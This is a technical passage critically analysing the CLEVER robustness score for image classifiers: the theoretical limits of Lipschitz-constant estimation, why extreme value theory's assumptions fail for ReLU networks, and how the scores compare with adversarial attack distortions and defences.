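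Finding the largest gradient norm is a global optimisation problem, and global optimisation has the same difficulty. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) proved in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* that a search method converges to the maximum of every Lipschitz function only if its points eventually fill the whole domain. If the function's Lipschitz constant is known, the best possible worst-case error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) after n evaluations in d dimensions. If the constant is only known to be finite, then for any method, any number of evaluations and any C > 0, there is a Lipschitz function on which the method misses the maximum by at least C with probability as close to 1 as desired.

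The known-constant limit comes from functions that are almost constant except for a spike, which Malherbe and Vayatis consider of little practical interest. They obtained faster rates for functions that fall steeply enough from a single maximum. In the best case the error shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations, but the exponent is divided by a quantity that includes (2√d)^d. For images with d = 3,072, that factor is about 10⁶²⁸¹, so the faster rate does not help.

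Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, studied the number of samples needed to estimate the Lipschitz constant itself. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the theorem in full. The function is defined on a cube with sides of length H and has continuous second derivatives, none larger than K in absolute value. An algorithm may query the function's value wherever it likes, without noise. To guarantee an error below ε for every such function in the ℓ2 norm, it needs at least

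n ≥ (HK / 20ε)^d

queries. The product HK limits how much the gradient can vary across the cube. If the required accuracy is a fortieth of that, the bound is 2^d, which is about 1,000 queries for 10 inputs, 10³⁰ for 100 inputs and 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. If the required accuracy is coarser than a twentieth, the bound drops below one query and says nothing. Huang did not try to optimise the constant 20.

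The exponent cannot be improved for this class of functions. Huang and colleagues' algorithm divides the cube into small cubes, fits a linear function in each by least squares and takes the largest norm of the fitted coefficients. Its number of queries grows at the same rate, (HK/ε)^d.

CLEVER queries gradients rather than values. For a smooth function, d + 1 values at nearby points approximate a gradient as closely as desired. Using gradients in an estimator such as the largest sampled norm therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d + 1, but the number still grows exponentially. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients jump at kinks, so no K exists. The problem is harder for these networks because nothing limits how suddenly a steep region can begin.

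A result on random samples shows where the dimension enters. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, considered the slopes between pairs of uniformly drawn points for a twice differentiable function. The probability that some pair comes within a small error, proportional to δ, of the true constant is at least

1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

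where κ depends on the dimension. The proof looks for two points close to the steepest location, one in a narrow cone along the gradient and one in the opposite cone. Being close costs a factor δ^d and lying in the cone costs δ^(d−1). A gradient already gives the slope in every direction, so gradient sampling avoids the second cost, but it still has to pay δ^d.

Multiplying the largest sampled slope by a safety factor, as Strongin's classical estimator does, doesn't help in the single-neuron example, because the sampled maximum is zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues rejected such estimates as provably unreliable. Their own method fits a smooth density to the sampled slopes and uses the upper end of its support as the estimate. It overestimated the true constant in every test on five functions, with as few as 100 data points, but all five functions have a single input, and 100 points cover an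 interval well.

### Sampling where the gradients are large

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, proposed a method that, unlike uniform sampling, uses earlier samples to decide where to sample next. It starts with the whole domain as one region. At each step it samples from the region with the highest score, which is the largest gradient norm found there plus a bonus that is greater for regions with few samples and widely varying gradients. At steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the setting they used, it cuts the highest-scoring region in half across its longest side. The method concentrates its samples in promising regions but never stops sampling the others, so its estimate converges to the true constant.

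On small trained networks, with 60,000 evaluations per method, the adaptive method was more accurate than uniform sampling. Dividing the domain into equal parts and sampling each equally made almost no difference. Nazarov and colleagues state that all their sampling algorithms return a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the error is in the same direction as with uniform sampling.

The improvement probably would not carry over to images. With 512,000 samples, the doubling schedule allows only 18 cuts, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 axes. The method also needs variation in the gradients to guide it. In the single-neuron example, every region has the same score as long as every sampled gradient is zero.

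Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that an incomplete sample cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the constant is a maximum over the entire space. The sample can give a lower confidence bound, a number that is below the true constant with a chosen probability. Keslin studies a simulation with noisy output, and the bound is the smallest constant λ for which some function with that constant still fits the data.

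The construction gives only a lower bound on L. A function with a small Lipschitz constant may be too flat to fit the observed differences, so the data can rule out small values of λ. Large values always remain possible, because a function can match every observation and rise steeply between them. Without noise, λ cannot be below the steepest observed slope, so the lower bound is certain, which is again the inequality S ≤ L.

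Keslin suggests that relaxing the confidence level makes the lower bound more likely to overestimate the constant, so that it can serve "in some sense" as an upper bound. But the relaxed guarantee ensures only that the bound lies below the constant with at least some small probability, not that it lies above the constant the rest of the time. Keslin also proves that the bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, but this guarantees nothing about the bound for any particular number of points.

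### Hardness of approximation

So far the estimator has treated the network as a black box. An algorithm that reads the weights can do much better. For the single-neuron network, it could compute the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the output weight of 100 by the length of u. Jordan and Dimakis's theorem concerns algorithms that can read the weights.

The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network within a factor of order m^(1−c), where m is the size of the network's description. Since c can be arbitrarily small, this factor can grow almost in proportion to m. The result covers the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The proof links the problem to finding the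 largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge, one of the hardest known problems to approximate.

The theorem rules out a fast deterministic estimator that is provably accurate for all ReLU networks. CLEVER samples points at random, so using the same argument to rule out a high-probability guarantee for it would require a corresponding assumption about randomised algorithms. The single-neuron example already rules out such a guarantee at the original settings.

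The theorem permits fast upper bounds that are always valid, such as Fast-Lip's, but no fast method can be proved to give a bound that is never far above the true constant. Because the theorem is about the worst case, it does not show that the networks people train are hard to analyse, and a heuristic could be accurate on all of them. Experiments are needed to test whether CLEVER is such a heuristic.

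Such experiments need the true constants for comparison. Jordan and Dimakis compute them with LipMIP, which encodes both the network and its backpropagation as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, and they consider it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

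## Theory: whether extreme value theory can supply the missing maximum

The largest sampled gradient norm never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant L, and CLEVER tries to estimate L by extrapolating from the samples. The curve it fits comes from a theorem about the maxima of random samples, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the gradients of real networks meet the theorem's conditions.

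### The theorem and its condition

Let Y be the gradient norm at a point drawn uniformly from the ball, and let F(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. The largest of n independent draws is at most y with probability F(y)^n. As n grows, this maximum moves towards the right endpoint of Y's distribution. To see the shape of its distribution, one has to rescale the maximum by subtracting a number b_n and dividing by a number a_n that shrinks as n grows.

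The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about the magnified maximum. Suppose there are numbers a_n > 0 and b_n such that

F(a_n·y + b_n)^n → G(y) as n → ∞,

and suppose G is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its probability on one point. Then, up to a shift and a stretch, G belongs to one of three families:

| Family | G(y) | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)) | all numbers |
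| Fréchet | exp(−y^(−k)) | y > 0, no upper end |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−(−y)^k) | y < 0, upper end at 0 |

If Y is uniform between 0 and 4, for example, the maximum of n draws is typically about 4/n below 4. With b_n = 4 and a_n = 4/n, the rescaled maximum converges to the reverse Weibull distribution with k = 1. Reversing the rescaling gives a distribution whose right endpoint is 4, the true maximum.

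The theorem restricts the form a limit can take but does not guarantee that one exists. Weng and colleagues include the condition that a limit exists when they state the theorem, but when they introduce the idea, they write that the maximum "can only follow" one of the three distributions.

### Bounded gradients and the Gumbel family

The CLEVER paper fits a reverse Weibull distribution because the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant L, which bounds its gradient norms. It argues that the limit distribution must therefore have a finite right endpoint, equal to L, and that only the reverse Weibull family has one. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* makes the same inference about the slopes of an unknown control system.

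The inference fails where it passes from Y to the limit. A bound on Y does not carry over to G, because the magnification can push the endpoint off to infinity. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, study distributions of this kind, which have a finite maximum and a Gumbel limit. One of their examples, scaled to end at 4 like the running example, is

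P(Y > y) = exp(−tan(πy/8)) for y between 0 and 4.

The tangent grows without limit as y approaches 4, so values very close to 4 are extremely rare. The maximum is typically about 3.64 for 1,024 draws and about 3.82 for a million. Halving the distance from the typical maximum to the endpoint requires squaring the number of draws. That distance is 7 times the spread of the maxima at 1,024 draws and 14 times at a million, and the ratio keeps growing.

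A reverse Weibull curve that matches the middle of the distribution of 1,024-draw maxima ends at about 3.82, barely above 3.81, the typical largest value among all 512,000 samples that CLEVER draws at its original settings. With a margin of 3, the score would be about 0.79 instead of the correct 0.75. The error is small in this example, but it is in the unsafe direction.

The reverse Weibull limit holds only if the share of the ball where the gradient norm is within t of L shrinks, at least approximately, like t^k as t goes to zero, where k is the shape parameter. Weng and colleagues do not prove that any network meets this condition.

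A smooth network plausibly meets the condition, but the exponent k is a problem. Suppose the gradient norm has a single peak inside the ball and falls off quadratically around it, as smooth functions usually do. The region where the norm is within t of its peak then has a width proportional to √t in each of the d input directions, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2). The exponent k is therefore d/2, which is 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image.

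As an idealised example, if the gradient norms ranged from 2 to 4 and the power law held exactly over the whole range, the largest of 512,000 sampled norms would typically be 2.02. The theorem would apply and the limit's right endpoint would be exactly L, but the largest sampled norm would be less than 1% of the way from 2 to 4, and the fit would have to extrapolate the rest.

### ReLU networks have no limit distribution

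An appendix to the CLEVER paper contains a result that undercuts the use of the theorem for ReLU networks. Theorem D.1 is about a network with one hidden layer of U ReLU units and d inputs. Each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary, and the U boundaries cut the input space into at most

M = C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d)

regions, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. Three units and two inputs give at most seven regions. Inside a region the margin is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and the gradient norm can take at most M different values. The theorem as printed describes the distribution function F as piecewise linear, but the proof shows that it is piecewise constant: F rises in jumps.

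The same reasoning applies to deeper ReLU networks, which also have finitely many on/off combinations, each with one gradient. The largest gradient norm in the ball, L, therefore occurs throughout a region that fills some share s of the ball's volume, so the gradient at a random point has norm exactly L with probability at least s.

This rules out a non-degenerate limit. When F is close to 1, F^n is close to exp(−n(1 − F)), so for the limit to lie strictly between 0 and 1 at some y, n(1 − F) must converge to a positive number. But 1 − F is zero at or above L and at least s below it, so n(1 − F) is either zero or at least ns, which grows without bound. The limit can only be 0 or 1, which means that all its probability sits on one point. Maxima of binomial variables also have no non-degenerate limit, because the largest possible value has positive probability. Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén's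 1983 textbook on extremes gives the general criterion, which concerns the size of the jumps in the tail.

To see what happens to CLEVER's batches in a simple case, suppose the gradient norm is 4 on a share s of the ball, 2 on 89% of it and 3 on the rest. CLEVER's original settings use 500 batches of 1,024 points each.

| Share s with norm 4 | Chance that one batch reaches it | Most likely batch maxima |
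|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.997% | all 500 equal 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% | about 49 equal 4, about 451 equal 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | all 500 equal 3 |

In the first row, the largest sampled norm is already L, so there is nothing to extrapolate. In the second, the maxima form two spikes, unlike any reverse Weibull curve, and the largest value is again L. In the third, every maximum equals 3 about 95% of the time. The maxima then carry no information about the steeper region, and a score of 3/3 = 1 would exceed the Lipschitz radius of 0.75.

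For a ReLU network, a batch large enough for the limit to matter is also large enough to sample the steepest region directly. A reverse Weibull curve might still describe the maxima of 1,024 draws well, because real networks have so many regions. With 1,024 hidden units and a CIFAR-10 image, M is 2^1,024, or about 10^308, and half a million samples from a distribution with that many possible values could look continuous. But the theorem would not justify using the curve in that case, and the only support for it would be an observed fit at one batch size.

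### What a finite batch can reveal

Even where a reverse Weibull limit exists, the theorem applies only as n goes to infinity and does not give the approximation error at n = 1,024. *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, which uses the same fit to estimate a Lipschitz constant for a robot's motion planner, states that its probability of a safe estimate holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples per batch.

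If every sample misses a steep region, as in the single-neuron network, the batch maxima are the same as if the region did not exist, so no fit to them can account for it. Extreme value theory avoids this problem only by assuming that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data, which rules out such regions.

### Estimating the endpoint

Fitting the reverse Weibull distribution can be difficult even when it is the right family. Maximum likelihood estimates usually have normally distributed errors in large samples, and standard errors depend on this. Smith showed in 1985 that the reverse Weibull is an exception for some values of its shape parameter k. The usual theory holds for k above 2. For k between 1 and 2, the estimate exists but its errors are not normal, and for k below 1, the likelihood has no maximum. The worked example for CLEVER has a fitted shape of 2, on the boundary of the range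 where the usual theory holds.

Large values of the shape parameter k satisfy Smith's condition but leave the endpoint nearly undetermined. As k grows, a reverse Weibull curve can keep its centre and width while its endpoint moves farther away, and the curve approaches a Gumbel curve. The table shows four curves with the same centre and nearly the same width for the worked example, which had ten batch maxima between 2.91 and 3.54, a margin of 3 and a true Lipschitz radius of 0.75.

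| Shape k | Scale b | Right endpoint a | Score 3/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 20 | 23.2 | 0.13 |

More data narrows the range, but slowly. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error formula for a related method, which fits the values above a high threshold. That method usually measures tail shape by ξ, which equals −1/k for a bounded tail, and the standard error of ξ estimated from n values is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For 500 values and ξ near zero, that is 0.045. Fits to batch maxima have errors of similar size, so 500 maxima cannot reliably distinguish k = 20 (ξ = −0.05) from a Gumbel curve, which has no endpoint. When k is 1,536, reducing the standard error to the size of ξ itself would take about 2.4 million values, all from the extreme tail.

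CLEVER's fit cannot be used to detect this problem, because it allows only the reverse Weibull family and so always returns a finite endpoint. Fits that allow the other families often do not return one. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies the theory to the prediction errors of networks, which typically have a finite maximum. Classical estimates of the shape still often implied an unbounded distribution, and the paper derives a new estimator that respects the bound. Fraga Alves and Neves describe the same problem in a study of athletics records, whose table of ultimate records has gaps where the estimated shape was near zero.

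Their own estimator does not need the shape. It takes the largest observation and adds a weighted average of gaps between high-ranking observations further down, so the estimate is always above the sample maximum. They prove that it converges to the true endpoint for a class of bounded distributions with a Gumbel limit. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) extends the result to reverse Weibull limits and reports that the estimator does better when k is above 2. An estimator like this would remove the need to choose between the two families, but it would not help with a ReLU network's jumps or a region that no sample reached, because its proof also assumes a regular tail and a growing sample.

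A jump at the top of the distribution can also distort the fitted shape. Zhou fitted tails to a toxicity classifier's scores for text from language models. For one model, many scores piled up just below the upper limit of 1, and the fitted ξ fell to −1.01. This corresponds to k ≈ 1, the point where maximum likelihood breaks down. After a transformation that removed the upper limit, ξ was −0.18. ReLU gradient norms can similarly pile up at L.

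### The goodness-of-fit evidence

Weng and colleagues support the reverse Weibull assumption with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed values, which is a step function, and the proposed curve. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the curve is correct, and the usual rule is to reject the curve when it is below 0.05.

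They ran the test for each image on 11 networks, with three kinds of target class and two norms, which makes 66 combinations. In 40 of them the test rejected no images. The lowest pass rate was 93.3%, for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, with the least likely class as the target and the ℓ2 norm. Every other network passed on at least 98% of images in every combination. Weng and colleagues conclude that the reverse Weibull distribution fits well and that the fitted endpoint is therefore a good estimate of L.

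These pass rates are too high for a correctly calibrated test. Even if every curve were exactly right, a test at the 0.05 level would reject about 5% of images by chance, or 25 out of 500. Forty combinations without a single rejection suggest that the test was lenient, probably because each curve was fitted to the same maxima it was then tested against. A fitted curve follows its own data more closely than the true curve does, and the standard p-values do not account for this.

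Statisticians have known about the effect since at least 1967, when Lilliefors published corrected thresholds for the normal distribution. In large samples, these are about a third lower than the standard ones. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) simulated 10,000 samples of 2,500 normal numbers each and found that the p-values bunched towards 1 when the test used a mean and variance estimated from each sample. In an example from *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019), the apparent confidence in a normal curve drops from 95.25% to 78.49% once the calculation allows for the estimated parameters.

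*On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics* (Capasso, Alessi and colleagues, 2008) shows with a simple example that a larger sample does not fix the problem. Its remedy is to simulate many samples from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and measure the gaps that remain. The CLEVER paper does not mention such a correction, which would lower the pass rates by an amount that the published figures are not enough to determine. The bounded ReLU network, whose rejection rate of 6.7% is above 5% even with the lenient test, would have an even higher rejection rate. It is also the network whose scores kept changing as the number of batches grew.

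A corrected test would still do little to narrow down the endpoint. On the ten maxima of the worked example, the largest gap for any of the four curves in the table is 0.17, and the standard test with ten values rejects only above 0.41, so it accepts both an endpoint of 3.6 and one of 23.2. With 500 maxima the threshold falls to 0.061, but the curves with shapes 5, 10 and 100, whose endpoints are 4.2, 5.2 and 23.2, differ by less than 0.05 everywhere. The gap between two cumulative curves is always small near the top, where both are close to 1, so the test depends mostly on the middle of the data. Moving 30 of the 500 maxima outwards by any distance changes the statistic by at most 0.06.

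Zhou gives an example in which fits passed a goodness-of-fit test but produced a bad estimate. In a pilot with 100 tail values per condition, all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails than Kolmogorov–Smirnov does, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. The estimated ξ differed by 0.28 between two conditions in the pilot, but by only 0.009 with 15 times as much data.

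*Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) goes further and uses the test to select the estimate. The paper needs a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of the training loss. It repeats the fit, keeps the constant from the fit with the highest p-value, and describes this step as certifying the constant. A high p-value shows that the fitted curve resembles the sampled maxima but does not prove an upper bound, and choosing the highest of several p-values makes it even less meaningful as a test. The paper also uses the fitted scale parameter as the constant, although the right endpoint is the location parameter.

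### What extrapolation can add

The sample maximum is biased downward, so some upward correction is reasonable, and fitting a curve bases that correction on the data. This extrapolation works well under favourable conditions. Suppose the gradient norms lie between 2 and 4 and have a smooth tail with shape parameter 4. The largest of 512,000 samples would typically be 3.93, and a fit to the 500 batch maxima should come out close to 4. Such shapes are most likely for functions of a few variables, the setting in which Wood and Zhang first used the method.

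A fit also gives a measure of its own uncertainty. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the fitted endpoint â itself. Their estimate is

L̂ = â + Φ⁻¹(ρ)·e,

where e is the standard error of â, ρ is the chosen probability that the estimate is at least L, and Φ⁻¹(ρ) is the number of standard errors that this probability requires. They first run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 0.05 level, and the algorithm reports failure if the test rejects the fit. The planner needs three such constants, so they give the whole guarantee a probability of ρ³, or about 86% when ρ is 95%.

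CLEVER could take the same step. If the endpoint of 3.6 in the worked example had a standard error of 0.2, the upper end at ρ = 95% would be 3.93 and the score would fall from 0.83 to 0.76. At ρ = 99% the upper end would be 4.07 and the score 0.74, just below the true radius of 0.75. This would improve on reporting 0.83 with no indication of error.

The probability ρ is conditional on several assumptions, however. The samples must be independent draws from the whole region. The batch maxima must follow a reverse Weibull distribution exactly, which the theorem provides only for infinitely large batches and only if a limit of that type exists. The shape parameter must be above 2, and there must be enough batches for the error in â to be close to normal. Under these assumptions, ρ describes how the estimate would vary across new batches drawn from the same ball. It does not include the chance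 that the reverse Weibull model is wrong, and passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not quantify that chance. In the three-region example with a share of 1 in 10 million, new batches would nearly always give 500 more maxima equal to 3, and nothing in those data would extend the interval to 4.

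## Experiments: CLEVER scores compared with attacks

A CLEVER score is too high if an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score. If the attack finds none that close, the score may still be too high. In the original CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with attack distortions.

### Networks, attacks and images

The experiments covered 11 networks. Four were trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, with the same four types for each dataset: a network with one hidden layer of softplus units (MLP), a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN), and two copies of the CNN with a defence added, one with defensive distillation (DD) and the other with bounded ReLU units (BReLU). The other three were ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, with public weights trained on ImageNet.

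The first attack was the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Given a target class t, it looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), 0 ).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original image. The second term is positive until the target class has the highest logit, and a binary search sets the weight c. The second attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. It takes many small steps, each moving every input value by the same amount in whichever direction favours the target class. Weng and colleagues tried eight total step sizes between 0.01 and 1 on each image and kept the smallest successful distortion.

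The comparison used 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, skipping images that the network already misclassified. The attacks and the scores used the same images and the same three target classes for each image: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so every score could be compared with a distortion.

### Average scores and average distortions

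Each cell in the table gives the average ℓ2 score followed by the average CW distortion. Bold marks the cells where the score is larger.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MLP | 1.409 / 2.575 | 1.432 / 1.833 | **1.383 / 1.128** |
| MNIST-CNN | 1.257 / 2.377 | 1.227 / 2.005 | 0.987 / 1.504 |
| MNIST-DD | 1.532 / 2.644 | 1.340 / 2.240 | 1.330 / 1.542 |
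| MNIST-BReLU | **3.312 / 2.349** | **2.565 / 1.923** | **1.583 / 1.404** |
| CIFAR-MLP | 0.620 / 1.123 | 0.597 / 0.673 | **0.599 / 0.262** |
| CIFAR-CNN | 0.156 / 0.836 | 0.146 / 0.372 | 0.123 / 0.188 |
| CIFAR-DD | 0.347 / 2.065 | 0.307 / 0.624 | 0.220 / 0.296 |
| CIFAR-BReLU | 0.140 / 0.407 | 0.103 / 0.303 | 0.052 / 0.152 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.524 / 0.628 | 0.466 / 0.595 | 0.234 / 0.287 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.357 / 0.767 | 0.299 / 0.647 | 0.134 / 0.212 |
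| MobileNet | 0.617 / 0.837 | 0.439 / 0.603 | 0.144 / 0.190 |

In 28 of the 33 combinations of network and target class, the average score is below the average distortion, as it should be for a lower bound. The same is true of the untargeted scores, which Weng and colleagues computed for the eight smaller networks. CW distortions are largest for the least likely class, smaller for the random class and smallest for the runner-up on all 11 networks, and the scores follow the same order on nine. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues added a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet. Its average scores were 0.14, 0.36 and 0.45 for the runner-up, random and least likely classes, against CW distortions of 0.21, 0.53 and 0.66.

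The score is not a lower bound, because in each of the five bold cells the average score is larger than the average distortion. This can only happen if at least one image has a score larger than its distortion.

The score is capped at R = 5, so a single image can add at most 5 to the total excess of scores over distortions. For the MNIST-BReLU network and the least likely class, the average excess is 0.963, so the score must be too high on at least 19% of the images. The true share could be much larger, because images with valid scores offset part of the excess.

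The CIFAR-MLP network has the largest relative error. With the runner-up class as the target, its average score is about 2.3 times the average distortion, so on at least one image the ratio must be at least that high. The Lipschitz radius can't exceed the distortion of a successful attack, so on that image the endpoint CLEVER fitted was less than half the true local Lipschitz constant. This network has a single hidden layer and smooth units, so neither depth nor jumps in ReLU gradients can explain the error.

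The scores of the two MLPs hardly depend on the target class. On CIFAR-10 the scores for the three target choices are 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599, while the CW distortion drops from 1.123 to 0.262. The runner-up class has the smallest margin by definition, so its fitted endpoint must usually have been smaller too. Otherwise its score would have dropped along with the distortion.

The ℓ∞ results contain one more violation, again on CIFAR-MLP with the runner-up as target, where the average score of 0.014 exceeds the average I-FGSM distortion of 0.013. The other average ℓ∞ scores are all below the average distortions of both attacks.

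### Violations on single images

Averages can hide violations, so Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose score was larger than their attack distortion. On Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the CW distortion on 25% of images for the least likely class, 23% for the random class and 15% for the runner-up, even though the average score was below the average distortion for all three. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the shares were between 0% and 4%. Weng and colleagues did not publish these counts for the smaller, non-ImageNet networks, where all the violations in the averages occurred.

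Their reply is that the score and the distortion differ by a fairly small amount on these Inception-v3 images. This is a reasonable defence for a rough estimate of robustness, where an error of a few per cent rarely matters. But the true minimum distortion may be smaller than the one the attack found, so the observed gap is only a lower bound on the error. The reply also doesn't apply to the CIFAR-MLP network.

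Weng and colleagues also took the small positive gap between the score and the CW distortion on most images as a sign that the CW attack is close to optimal. That conclusion requires the score to be a true lower bound, and it wasn't one on a quarter of the Inception-v3 images for one target type. They suggest that a large gap may mean that a stronger, undiscovered attack exists, but it can also mean that the bound is loose.

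No ImageNet score violated the bound in the ℓ∞ norm, but this was an easy test to pass. The average ℓ∞ scores were between 0.001 and 0.003, where 1 is the full brightness range. One step on the usual 0–255 scale is 0.004, so these scores covered only changes too small to store in an ordinary image file. The I-FGSM distortions were also larger than necessary, because the smallest step size tried was 0.01. For MobileNet and the runner-up, I-FGSM averaged 0.010, while the CW attack averaged 0.006 even though it is not designed for this norm.

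The CW attack also missed smaller ℓ2 perturbations. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as target, its average ℓ2 distortion was 2.065, compared with 1.540 for I-FGSM.

### The SLOPE baseline

Weng and colleagues also ran Wood and Zhang's slope method on the eight smaller networks, as a baseline called SLOPE. Its average scores were larger than the CW distortions in all 24 combinations of network and target class, in both norms. For the CIFAR-CNN network with the runner-up class as the target, SLOPE gave 2.195 in ℓ2, about 12 times the CW distortion of 0.188, while CLEVER gave 0.123. On MNIST, every average SLOPE score in ℓ2 was above the cap of 5, and the largest was 52. Some of the ℓ∞ scores were above 1, which would mean that no image could change the network's answer.

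One would expect random slopes to fail this way in high dimensions. Both methods extrapolate in the same way, so CLEVER's advantage comes from sampling gradient norms. The paper has no baseline that uses the largest sampled gradient norm without extrapolation. The attack comparison therefore doesn't show whether the extreme value step improves the score.

### What the scores implied about two defences

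Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one. It reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image with and without distillation, and they concluded that the defence does not significantly increase robustness. Their *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) traced the apparent protection to the very large logits of a distilled network, which made the earlier attacks fail. After they scaled the logits down and made two other small changes, a standard attack worked on 96.4% of MNIST images. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a new variant and acknowledges that attackers can evade the original.

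The table gives the average untargeted ℓ2 results for the defended and undefended networks.

| Network | CW distortion | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MLP | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST-CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST-DD | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST-BReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-MLP | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-DD | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-BReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Distillation raised the CLEVER score by 20% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, and the CW distortion by 3% and 46%, respectively. Large logits don't inflate the score, because multiplying every logit by 20 also multiplies the margin and the gradient norms by 20, and the factor cancels. Weng and colleagues concluded that distillation makes a network more resilient. Their data support a modest increase in the distortion an attacker needs, a much weaker result than the original claim that attacks would nearly always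 fail.

On MNIST, bounded ReLU units, whose output never exceeds 1, raised the targeted ℓ2 scores by factors of 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6 for the three target types, and Weng and colleagues again concluded that the network had become more resilient. But the CW distortions in the same table fell by 1% to 7%, so choosing the network with the higher targeted scores would have brought no gain against the CW attack. One possible cause is that a bounded unit has zero slope at both ends of its range. If many units are at either end at the sampled points, which lie at a distance of about 5 from the image, the sampled gradients are small even when the margin is steep close to the image.

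Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested bounded ReLU units on their own networks. The unmodified CW attack succeeded on every image. Bounded units alone raised the average distortion from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. Adding the other half of the proposed defence, training on noisy images, raised it to 2.58 on MNIST and 0.67 on CIFAR-10.

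On CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues found that bounded units lowered both the score and the CW distortion, and they called the defence ineffective there. The score was therefore right about this defence on CIFAR-10 but badly wrong about it on the other data set.

### Ranking networks

A score that is too high on some images could still rank networks correctly. The untargeted results above give mixed support for this. On CIFAR-10 the score and the CW distortion rank the networks in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. On MNIST both put the distilled network first, but the plain CNN is second by distortion and last by score. Among the ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 has the lowest ℓ2 score for every target type, while CW distortions place it first for random targets and second for the other two.

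*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used the score on a larger scale, to compare 18 ImageNet models. Several of the researchers had also worked on CLEVER. They plotted I-FGSM distortions, CW distortions and CLEVER scores against accuracy, and all three tended to fall as accuracy rose. AlexNet, the oldest model, ranked as the most robust. This is the best evidence that the score tracks broad differences between architectures, although the paper reports no rank correlation between the score and the attacks.

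Their fitted curves also suggest further violations. For random targets, with e as the classification error, the curves are (2.1 + 1.1 ln e) × 10⁻⁵ for the CW distortion per pixel and (12.5 + 4.6 ln e) × 10⁻⁶ for the score. The most accurate model, NASNet, has an error of 17.3%, for which the formulas give a distortion of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a score of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. A lower bound could not exceed the distortion on the same images. This evidence is weaker than the 2018 averages, because the attacks used 1,000 images and the scores only 100 of them, and a fitted curve can be inaccurate for individual models.

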